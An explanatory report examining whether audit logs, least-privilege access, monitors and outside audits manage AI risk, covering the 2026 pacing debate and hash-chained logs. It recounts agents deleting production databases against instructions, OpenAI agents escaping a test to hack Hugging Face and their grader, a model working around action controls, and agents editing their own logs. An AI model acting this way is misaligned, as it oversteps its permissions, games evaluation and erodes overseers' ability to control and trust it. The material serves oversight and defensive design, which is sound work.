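# Do audit logs, access controls and similar oversight tools reduce AI risk without slowing development?

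## What are these oversight tools, and what would count as success?

Oversight tools let people record what AI systems do, limit what they can access, monitor them as they work and have outsiders check the results. Most come from older practices in computer security and financial auditing. The need for them in AI grew as companies began to hand whole tasks to AI agents, and grew further in 2026, when agents being tested broke into real systems.

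An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, often for hours and without a person approving each step. An agent might run a database command itself, whereas a chatbot that isn't an agent would write the command for an engineer to run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. It also distinguishes the developer, which builds the system, from the deployer, which runs it and serves it to users, though the same company often does both.

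### One repair job

Suppose part of an online shop's customer database is corrupt, so some orders no longer match the people who placed them. An engineer asks a coding agent, which the shop rents from an AI developer, to repair the damage.

The software around the model first combines the engineer's request, a description of the available tools and any stored notes into one text, which it passes to the model. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then requests a tool, perhaps a query that counts the broken orders. The software runs the query, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a step limit. The full saved text, including instructions, written reasoning, actions and results, is the transcript of the run.

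An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system or person did, which someone can check later. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "a chronological record of system activities". The shop's database keeps an audit log that lists each command, the account that sent it and the time. An investigator would want both the transcript, which contains the reasons the model wrote down, and the database log, which shows what happened to the data, including anything that people or other programs did in the same hour. NIST's *audit trail* sets the standard that such a record should allow someone to reconstruct the sequence of events from beginning to end. For an agent, Pirch and colleagues would log tool calls, permission checks, uses of passwords and keys, changes to the agent's stored memory and network requests, among other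 events.

Access controls are software-enforced rules about who or what may use a model, file, network or tool. A careful shop follows the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The agent's account can then read the orders table and write to a copy of it, but cannot delete tables, open the backups or reach the payment system. The engineer might also run the whole job in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and move the repaired table to the live site by hand.

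Unlike a written instruction to an agent, an access control can block an action the agent attempts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked, as Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. It was working in a test environment but used an access token with broad permissions, according to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*. A token valid only for the test environment would have kept the agent out of the live database, whether or not it followed its instructions.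 Fortune (2025) reported a similar loss in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on changes.

Monitors are automated checks on what the agent does. A live monitor runs while the agent works and can block an action or stop the run. In the shop, it might hold back a command to delete a table until the engineer confirms it. An offline monitor reads the transcript afterwards. Monitors also differ in how much of the run they review. Copying a table, compressing a file and sending a file to another server are each ordinary steps in database work, but together they can leak the customer list. For this reason, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a live monitor that reviews the whole run so far, can pause it and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

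In an outside audit, people who do not work for an AI developer examine the company or its systems. They would ask whether the developer tests its agents as it claims to, how much activity its monitors actually check, and who inside the company can switch them off. They would probably never see the shop's repair job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information cannot replace outside audits, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

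### What each tool does, and who runs it

The tools do four jobs. They prevent a harmful act, detect it, respond to it, or help someone investigate it afterwards. Responsibility for them falls on different parties:

| | Developer of the model | Business using the model | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Sandboxes for research; rules on who may use a model | Least-privilege accounts; human approval of risky actions | Standards for the company to meet |
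| Detect | Live and offline monitors | Alerts from databases and networks | Independent tests of models and safeguards |
| Respond | Pausing a run; suspending a user | Cancelling the agent's credentials; restoring backups | Reports to boards and regulators |
| Investigate | Transcripts and internal logs | Logs of its own systems | Outside audits and incident reviews |

Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards for AI systems, labels each safeguard with the party able to implement it. It assigns agent permissions, user approval of agent actions and the logging of those actions to "model consumers", meaning organisations such as the shop. It assigns threat detection and incident response to both model consumers and AI developers. The split follows from what each party has access to, since an AI developer cannot narrow the permissions on the shop's database and the shop cannot see whether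 someone is misusing the same model elsewhere. Outsiders see only what the shop or the developer agrees to show them or is legally required to disclose.

Developers pair these tools with alignment, training that makes a model less likely to attempt harmful or unauthorised actions. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's safeguards rely on monitoring, alignment and security limits together. Oversight tools are meant for cases where alignment has failed. Pirch and colleagues design for such cases throughout, treating the model as a completely untrusted component, much as an operating system treats its users.

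### Four conditions for success

These tools manage the risk of AI only if four conditions hold. They must cover the activity that matters. A person or program must detect the danger before the harm is done. The system under oversight must be unable to defeat the records and limits. And the burden the tools impose must be bearable.

Coverage is the share of AI activity that a tool records or checks. Chan and colleagues note one gap: some cloud providers promise certain business customers not to log their use of a model, because those customers worry about their trade secrets. Live monitoring can continue, since it does not require storing the text. A larger gap comes from open weights, the model files that some developers publish for anyone to download and run, because no deployer monitors a person who runs such a model on private hardware. There is also a gap inside AI companies. Brundage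 and colleagues want audits to include systems that a developer uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being sold.

Intervening in time is difficult because agents work fast. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that developers can build agents that record their own activity automatically and in detail, but that agents operate at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring. OpenAI designed its expanded monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, Maundrill reported. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for stopping model workloads on the company's research computers, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those response times may be fast enough for an intrusion that develops over a day. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Only a limit set in advance, or a live monitor that holds each risky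 action until it has checked it, can prevent harm that happens so quickly.

The requirement that a system be unable to defeat its own oversight is where AI differs most from older uses of logs and permissions. Pirch and colleagues attacked four widely used open-source agents and tampered with the log files of three. They propose a remedy that is standard in operating systems, in which only the software around the model may write to the log, and it may add entries but never change old ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model built for very long tasks had worked around controls on its actions during internal use, after which the company paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. In an outside audit, the company is the party that might defeat the check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors rely heavily on what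 the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest.

Oversight tools burden several groups of people. Detailed logs take money to store and expertise to read, and Chan and colleagues stress that a record of what an agent did for someone can amount to a record of that person's life. Approval requests tire users, and Pirch and colleagues expect them to grant too much, as they did with permission requests on mobile phones. Monitors also flag some harmless actions as dangerous, and each false positive may interrupt somebody's work. OpenAI called the first version of its whole-run monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

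### A simple formula

For tools that work by catching harmful acts, three quantities determine the result:

**share of harmful acts stopped = coverage × detection rate × share of detections acted on in time**

Each quantity applies only to the harmful acts counted by the one before it, so the share stopped can be low even when most of the quantities are high. In a hypothetical company, monitors cover 90% of the places where harmful acts occur, flag 80% of the harmful acts there, and lead to action in time in half of those cases. Of 100 harmful acts, the monitors cover 90 and flag 72, and the company stops 36 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36), while the other 64 go ahead.

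The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the larger factors does little. The result would rise only to 0.45 if the company bought a perfect detector, but to about 0.65 if it kept the old one and acted in time on 90% of alerts.

Coverage in the formula is the share of *harmful* acts that a tool can observe, which may be well below the share of all activity it can observe. A developer that monitors 99% of its traffic will still miss most misuse if the people planning it prefer open-weight models.

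An additional oversight tool helps to the extent that it catches harmful acts the others miss. Two separate systems that each stop 36% of harmful acts would together stop about 59% if their failures were unrelated, but barely more than 36% if they missed nearly all the same acts. A single system can also have several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, automated reviewers, investigators and a human response. When an early stage decides what the later ones examine, they can't catch what it misses, so two stages that each catch 90% of the harmful acts that reach them catch 81% together.

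The formula leaves out some things that matter. It ignores severity, counting a corrupted table and a stolen customer list as one act each. It also has no term for false positives, so a monitor that stopped everything would get a perfect score. An access control that blocks an act needs no separate detection or response, and its value depends on how many harmful acts the rule covers and whether the rule can be bypassed. An audit log that someone reads a week later scores zero on the last factor, though it may allow the company to prevent the next incident.

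### Three kinds of risk

How well the tools work also depends on where the danger comes from. In misuse, a person intends the harm, such as when someone with a stolen password tells the shop's agent to copy out the customer records and it does as told. Controls on who may use the agent matter most here, along with logs that tie each action to an account. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, such as when the agent misreads the task and deletes the wrong table. Least privilege and a separate backup deal with much of this, and an agent that has only made a mistake has no reason to hide it.

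The remaining kind is an AI system acting against its instructions, such as an agent that identifies the live database as off limits but changes it anyway to finish the job. Such a system may look for ways around the oversight tools. OpenAI found that earlier models tended to stop when they hit a barrier, while its long-running model often kept trying. Actual cases do not always fit one category. The OECD's entry on PocketOS attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which makes it an accident, while Chandler's report stresses the instructions that the agent ignored.

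Brundage and colleagues group the risks a little differently. They put accidents and the pursuit of wrong goals together as "unintended" behaviour, and also include the theft of models or data and social harms such as addiction to AI. Theft fits under misuse, but addiction does not fit well in any category, and permissions and action logs probably do little about it.

### Three meanings of "slowing development"

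Oversight can slow AI development in three ways, and people who disagree about whether it does sometimes mean different ones. It can add a steady overhead of computing, waiting and staff time to every run while a tool is in use. It can cause a one-off delay, when work waits for a new safeguard and then resumes at its old speed. It can also cause a halt, which stops the work with no fixed date for starting again. Every check uses some resources, so oversight always adds some overhead, and the useful question is how much. The claim that oversight slows nothing is much easier to defend if it means only that oversight doesn't cause halts.

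In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its testing for a time and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, Maundrill reported. It also paused parts of its work on Astra, then its latest model. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. By late October OpenAI was describing its safeguards for outside use of Astra, so the apparent halt became a delay of weeks.

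Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing AI development so that safety work can keep up, whereas an oversight tool slows development as a side effect. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists "pacing the frontier" as a separate policy from monitoring, security and incident response. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. OpenAI kept Astra's workloads paused until it had moved them to stricter security controls, and a company that had built those controls earlier might have had no reason to pause.

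## Who thinks the tools are enough, and who wants a slowdown?

Almost everyone wants AI companies to keep logs, limit what agents can reach and monitor what they do, but people disagree about whether that is enough and whether governments should require it. The disagreement sharpened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that security practitioners largely blamed a company that had neglected basic precautions, while AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment that will grow more dangerous as agents become more capable. Better tools would address the practitioners' concern, but the researchers' concern is also a reason to want a slowdown.

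### Ordinary tools, properly used

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for relying on such tools in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think people focus too much on two extremes. One is relying on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. The other is having a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or the product loses to a less safe competitor. Between these extremes they list several controls, most of which engineers already use on other systems: auditing, monitoring, least privilege, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold, and designs that make an agent's actions reversible.

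Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the premise that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. If they are right, overseers can use AI too, and controlling an agent is a manageable engineering problem. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think people can stop a capable system from gaining power over its surroundings, which is the purpose of access controls.

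They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence. The example fits less well inside an AI company, where customers do not see what agents do during tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified their view. In September 2026 they wrote that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and control will keep up with capabilities only if companies invest in it. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Two months earlier, in *What will be left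 for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had written that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. She also says that stories about rogue machines help OpenAI avoid responsibility.

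Security managers also argue, on practical grounds, that staff will use agents whatever the rules say. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of security, writes that when a company refuses to allow agents, employees connect them to its systems on their own. He calls this "shadow adoption" and says it leaves the company with no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when companies allow them, but his account is plausible anyway, since people avoid the approved route when it is slow.

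Clinton also describes a case in which limits held while an agent's abilities grew. In November 2025 Anthropic upgraded the model behind an agent that helps staff handle technical incidents, and changed nothing else. For the first time, the agent found the cause of a fault and asked another agent to write the repair. A person still had to review the repair before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should set limits on access and actions without assuming that a model's abilities will stay the same. But the agent in this case had no reason to evade review, so the case is weak evidence that such limits would hold for an agent that did.

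Underhill (2026), in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, likewise stresses that security teams must secure the agents already in use, whatever AI leaders decide about the pace of development. That is true, but it doesn't address how fast developers should build more capable agents.

Critics dispute both the argument and its premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Offices could take years to adopt agents that are hard to control from the start. After two outside organisations published analyses of the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

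Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". This alone does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with people who use AI. But it means oversight depends on how far people can trust the AI they use as a monitor, and according to Semafor's technology newsletter, such monitoring still falls short.

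### More time for the tools to catch up

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published by employees of the leading AI companies on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described the letter as a request for the ability to slow down if needed.

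The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives two reasons why society may need "the option to buy time". AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country also faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. The extra time would be used to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signers want it partly so that oversight tools can improve, and they do not present a slowdown as a substitute for those tools.

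The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, including some from senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz quotes a count that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior people believe, but not of what most employees think.

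The signers also disagree among themselves. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who uses the name viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. A Google DeepMind researcher called Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters, which is a reason to doubt present tools.

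OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and then went further. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called monitoring the most urgent place to start, and wanted the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that if a company cannot meet a safety standard without slowing down, the standard should come first. Anthropic, in a post about its own incidents, called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

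Amodei (2026) makes the fullest argument for this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says he changed his mind because AI began to speed up AI research considerably from about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast.

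Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but a slowdown makes sense now. He argues that earlier models could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling agents that can. Researchers have plenty to study in current models. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

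His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Without them, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had done the same. Under this plan, pacing depends on oversight tools and also gives them time to improve.

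In November he outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete. In the same essay he rejected stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws put more weight on pace. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

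The case for a slowdown assumes that companies would use the time well and that rivals would keep to a deal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement even though all would gain if everyone kept it.

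The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that any agreement could work. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) argues that American companies lead by a few months at most, and that most controls apply in only one country and don't affect models people run on their own machines. He calls pauses, access limits and compulsory off switches futile, so his argument counts against some of the tools as much as against a slowdown. It applies most directly to misuse, since a developer can still limit and monitor its own agents, whatever models other people download.

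### A halt before better oversight

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the letter was far too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he writes of the "utter futility" of human security measures once AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest. He also asks how oversight would solve the problem. People could watch a system closely and still be unable to stop it.

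Soares also argues from the size of the risk. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at 90% or more, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, it would close immediately. His argument works even with the lowest figure, since nobody would keep open a bridge with a 2% chance of collapse. The comparison is weaker on feasibility, because one authority can close a bridge and drivers can use another, whereas stopping AI would require many companies and countries to act together.

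The Hugging Face attack lends some support to Soares's doubts about oversight. Amodei recounts that OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. A system that learns to defeat a grader might also learn to defeat a monitor.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. Logs and audits might help produce the scientific consensus, but on this view they could not justify developing superintelligence before that consensus existed.

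Company leaders accept a narrower restriction. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's belief that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but he disputes whether they will work on much more capable systems. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the field so that rivals copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate.

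Amodei responds to calls for a halt by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society should identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each. They also note that the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If that pattern continues, people will have time to respond to each warning. The safety researchers they disagree with expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, in which case later warnings may not come.

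*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would use the tools to decide when to halt, with tests for dangerous capabilities triggering a pause across leading developers. It cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 98% at least somewhat agreed that AI companies should run such tests and 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People who agree on that principle may still disagree about which results are dangerous enough to require a pause.

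### The cost of compulsion

The US government has so far preferred voluntary oversight. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

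Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, whose leaders have backed calls for an AI bill, take control of Congress in January.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour many oversight tools but oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly oppose attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Nuclear regulators could at least track enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent,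 and rivals can match the leading models within months. They argue that enforcing such a policy would require governments to license models, restrict open weights, and keep tightening the rules as the technology spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people on both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, so their objection to licensing does not extend to audits.

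Others distrust regulation more generally. *Radical Optionality* describes the writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters often compare AI with nuclear energy, which they think governments over-regulated. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that governments have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, so even a sensible aim can lead to costly rules.

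Open weights are a particular concern. When agents attacked Hugging Face, limits on the leading American models prevented the company from using them in its defence, so it used Chinese ones instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights that July, but said it had "never advocated for a ban" on them, according to Willison (2026).

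OpenAI did sign that letter. Lehane proposes applying safety requirements only to the few well-resourced companies with the most capable systems, which would exempt startups and small developers. This would reduce the burden and ease some of the worry that rules would entrench the largest firms. It would also leave a gap in coverage, which could widen if open models approach today's frontier, as Lehane expects.

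Compulsory logging would also affect privacy. Employers can have Claude Cowork, Anthropic's workplace agent, send their security systems a record of every tool it uses and who was using it. By default the record includes what the user typed, and Clinton advises companies to settle any privacy questions before they turn on the logging. Most employees never had a choice about such records, and a legal duty to keep them would take that choice away from companies too.

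### What a passed audit proves

Some critics worry less about the burden of audits than about the trust people place in them. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes how tests of AI models can be trusted too much. Researchers had measured how well models could persuade people, but the participants had little or nothing to lose by agreeing. In some tests, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. The researchers acknowledged their study's limits, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that readers still tend to treat such results as evidence about safety. These results could make a model seem more dangerous than it is, but a harmless result in an artificial test could just as easily make a model seem safer than it is.

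An outsider may also have too little material to check. Writing with three co-authors on their blog *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Google published neither the agents' code nor the logs of the run, so nobody outside Google could tell whether the agents had copied existing work. This was a product demonstration, not a safety audit, but a safety auditor without logs would face the same problem.

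False comfort does harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. Soares criticizes the *Pacing the Frontier* letter for this, saying the phrase "security measures" leaves readers feeling that normal techniques can handle the problem. At the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that AI works as intended, Open Magazine reported. Audits can build that confidence honestly if a company can fail them and the public hears when one does, but a weak audit could raise confidence just as much, at least for a while.

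Supporters of audits reply that audits should be stronger. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. OpenAI has endorsed California bills that would designate qualified assessors and set rules on auditors' independence. Neither measure addresses the problem Xerxes raised, because even an honest auditor with full access cannot test how a model will behave in every situation that matters.

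### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Tests and incident records can show whether monitors catch today's agents, whether agents get past limits on their access, and how much work the safeguards delay. They can show less about future agents, so people who agree about the Hugging Face incident still draw different conclusions from it. Researchers can also measure how quickly open models catch up with the leading ones. Schneier's pessimism and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience both depend on that lag staying short.

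Some apparent disputes about facts are partly about what words mean. In September, Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening, while Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, because Lehane meant AI systems that drive successive generations of AI independently, and Amodei meant AI's growing role in building the next generation.

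Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Roughly, a delay is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the benefit it postpones. Suppose waiting a year would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Two people who accept both figures could still disagree, because one gives more weight to patients who need new treatments now and the other to future generations. Amodei feels both concerns. He wants to slow down, but he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

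People also disagree about who must prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for restrictions when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm. Under the prohibition called for in 2025, developers would have to wait until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. When the evidence is unclear, development would continue under the first rule but stop under the second. Better logs and audits could reduce the number of unclear cases, but people would still have to choose a rule for the rest.

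## Do audit logs reveal dangerous behaviour in time to matter?

An audit log can establish what an AI agent did only if it contains the right details, nobody has altered it and somebody reads it. In the incidents of 2026, the records were mostly detailed enough for investigators to work out what happened. The usual problem was that nobody read them for weeks or months.

### What a log has to contain

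In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that looks up customer records, then drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something private. To let an investigator work out what happened, they argue, the log should record who made the request, which agent acted and which tool it used for every action that might matter, along with the exact instructions the agent gave the tool, the result, the time, and any approval or refusal.

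Many logs contain less than this. One might show that an agent queried a database at 10:14, but not what it asked for or what came back. Another might show the email that an agent sent but not an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, so an investigator cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or kept rewording the email until it passed the check. Logs also tend to omit how work passes between agents. If agent A asks agent B for help and B fetches private data, a log that names only B does not show that the request came from A.

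A single missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they acknowledge it is not a deep result. For example, a rule might say that an agent may delete a table only after a person has approved. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether any deletion broke the rule, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

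The agent must also be unable to write to the log, so Pirch and colleagues let only the software around the model do that. Otherwise an agent could delete records to hide something it did wrong, or just to tidy up files.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Even if the agent cannot access the log, a dishonest administrator or an intruder with a stolen administrator password can still alter it. A hash chain can make such changes detectable, but it cannot prevent them.

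It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)**

Here eᵢ is entry i in the log, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. H is the hash function, and the symbol ‖ means joining the values on either side of it end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain begins with an agreed starting value, h₀.

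Real systems often use a function called SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses a toy function that divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the online shop's log gives each entry a two-digit code, and the chain starts from h₀ = 50.

| Entry | Code (eᵢ) | Joined to the previous fingerprint | New fingerprint (hᵢ) |
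|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the orders table | 12 | 5012 | 65 |
| 2. Agent exports the customer list | 45 | 6545 | 46 |
| 3. Agent saves the repaired table | 30 | 4630 | 71 |

Later, somebody tries to hide the export by changing entry 2 to "agent counts the orders", which has the code 20. An auditor then recalculates the chain. The first fingerprint is still 65, but the second is now calculated from 6520, which gives 21 instead of the 46 in the log. Entry 3 no longer matches either, although nobody changed it, because 2130 gives 93 instead of 71. The auditor can find the altered entry by looking for the first mismatch.

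A more careful forger would also recalculate the later fingerprints, storing 21 and 93 in place of 46 and 71, so that the altered chain is consistent. To catch this, someone has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint where the forger can't change it. An auditor who received the number 71 at the time would know that a log ending in 93 had changed. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a chain with no internal errors, and an auditor can detect that with the same outside copy.

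Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on four levels. The lowest level is a log that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The second is a log that accepts only additions, the third is a hash chain, and the highest is a log with digital signatures. Signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it, provided no forger has the signing key.

Even a perfect chain proves only that the log has not changed since the software wrote it. If the software wrote "counted the orders" while the agent was exporting the customer list, the false entry would still get a valid fingerprint. A chain also cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Nian and colleagues leave open the related problem that a missing approval step could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that markers at the start and end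 of each stage might distinguish the two cases.

A second record from a different source, such as the shop's database log, helps with both weaknesses, but only if somebody compares the two.

### Logging in practice

Popular open-source agents fall well short of this standard. Pirch and colleagues checked four of them for nine protections common in operating systems. They rated system logging as absent in OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, and as partial in Nvidia's NemoClaw. The agents do keep session logs, but the model can reach them directly. Pirch and colleagues class log files as temporary data, which the software may delete when a task ends. Commercial coding assistants, which the study left out, may have better logs because their makers control the surrounding software more tightly.

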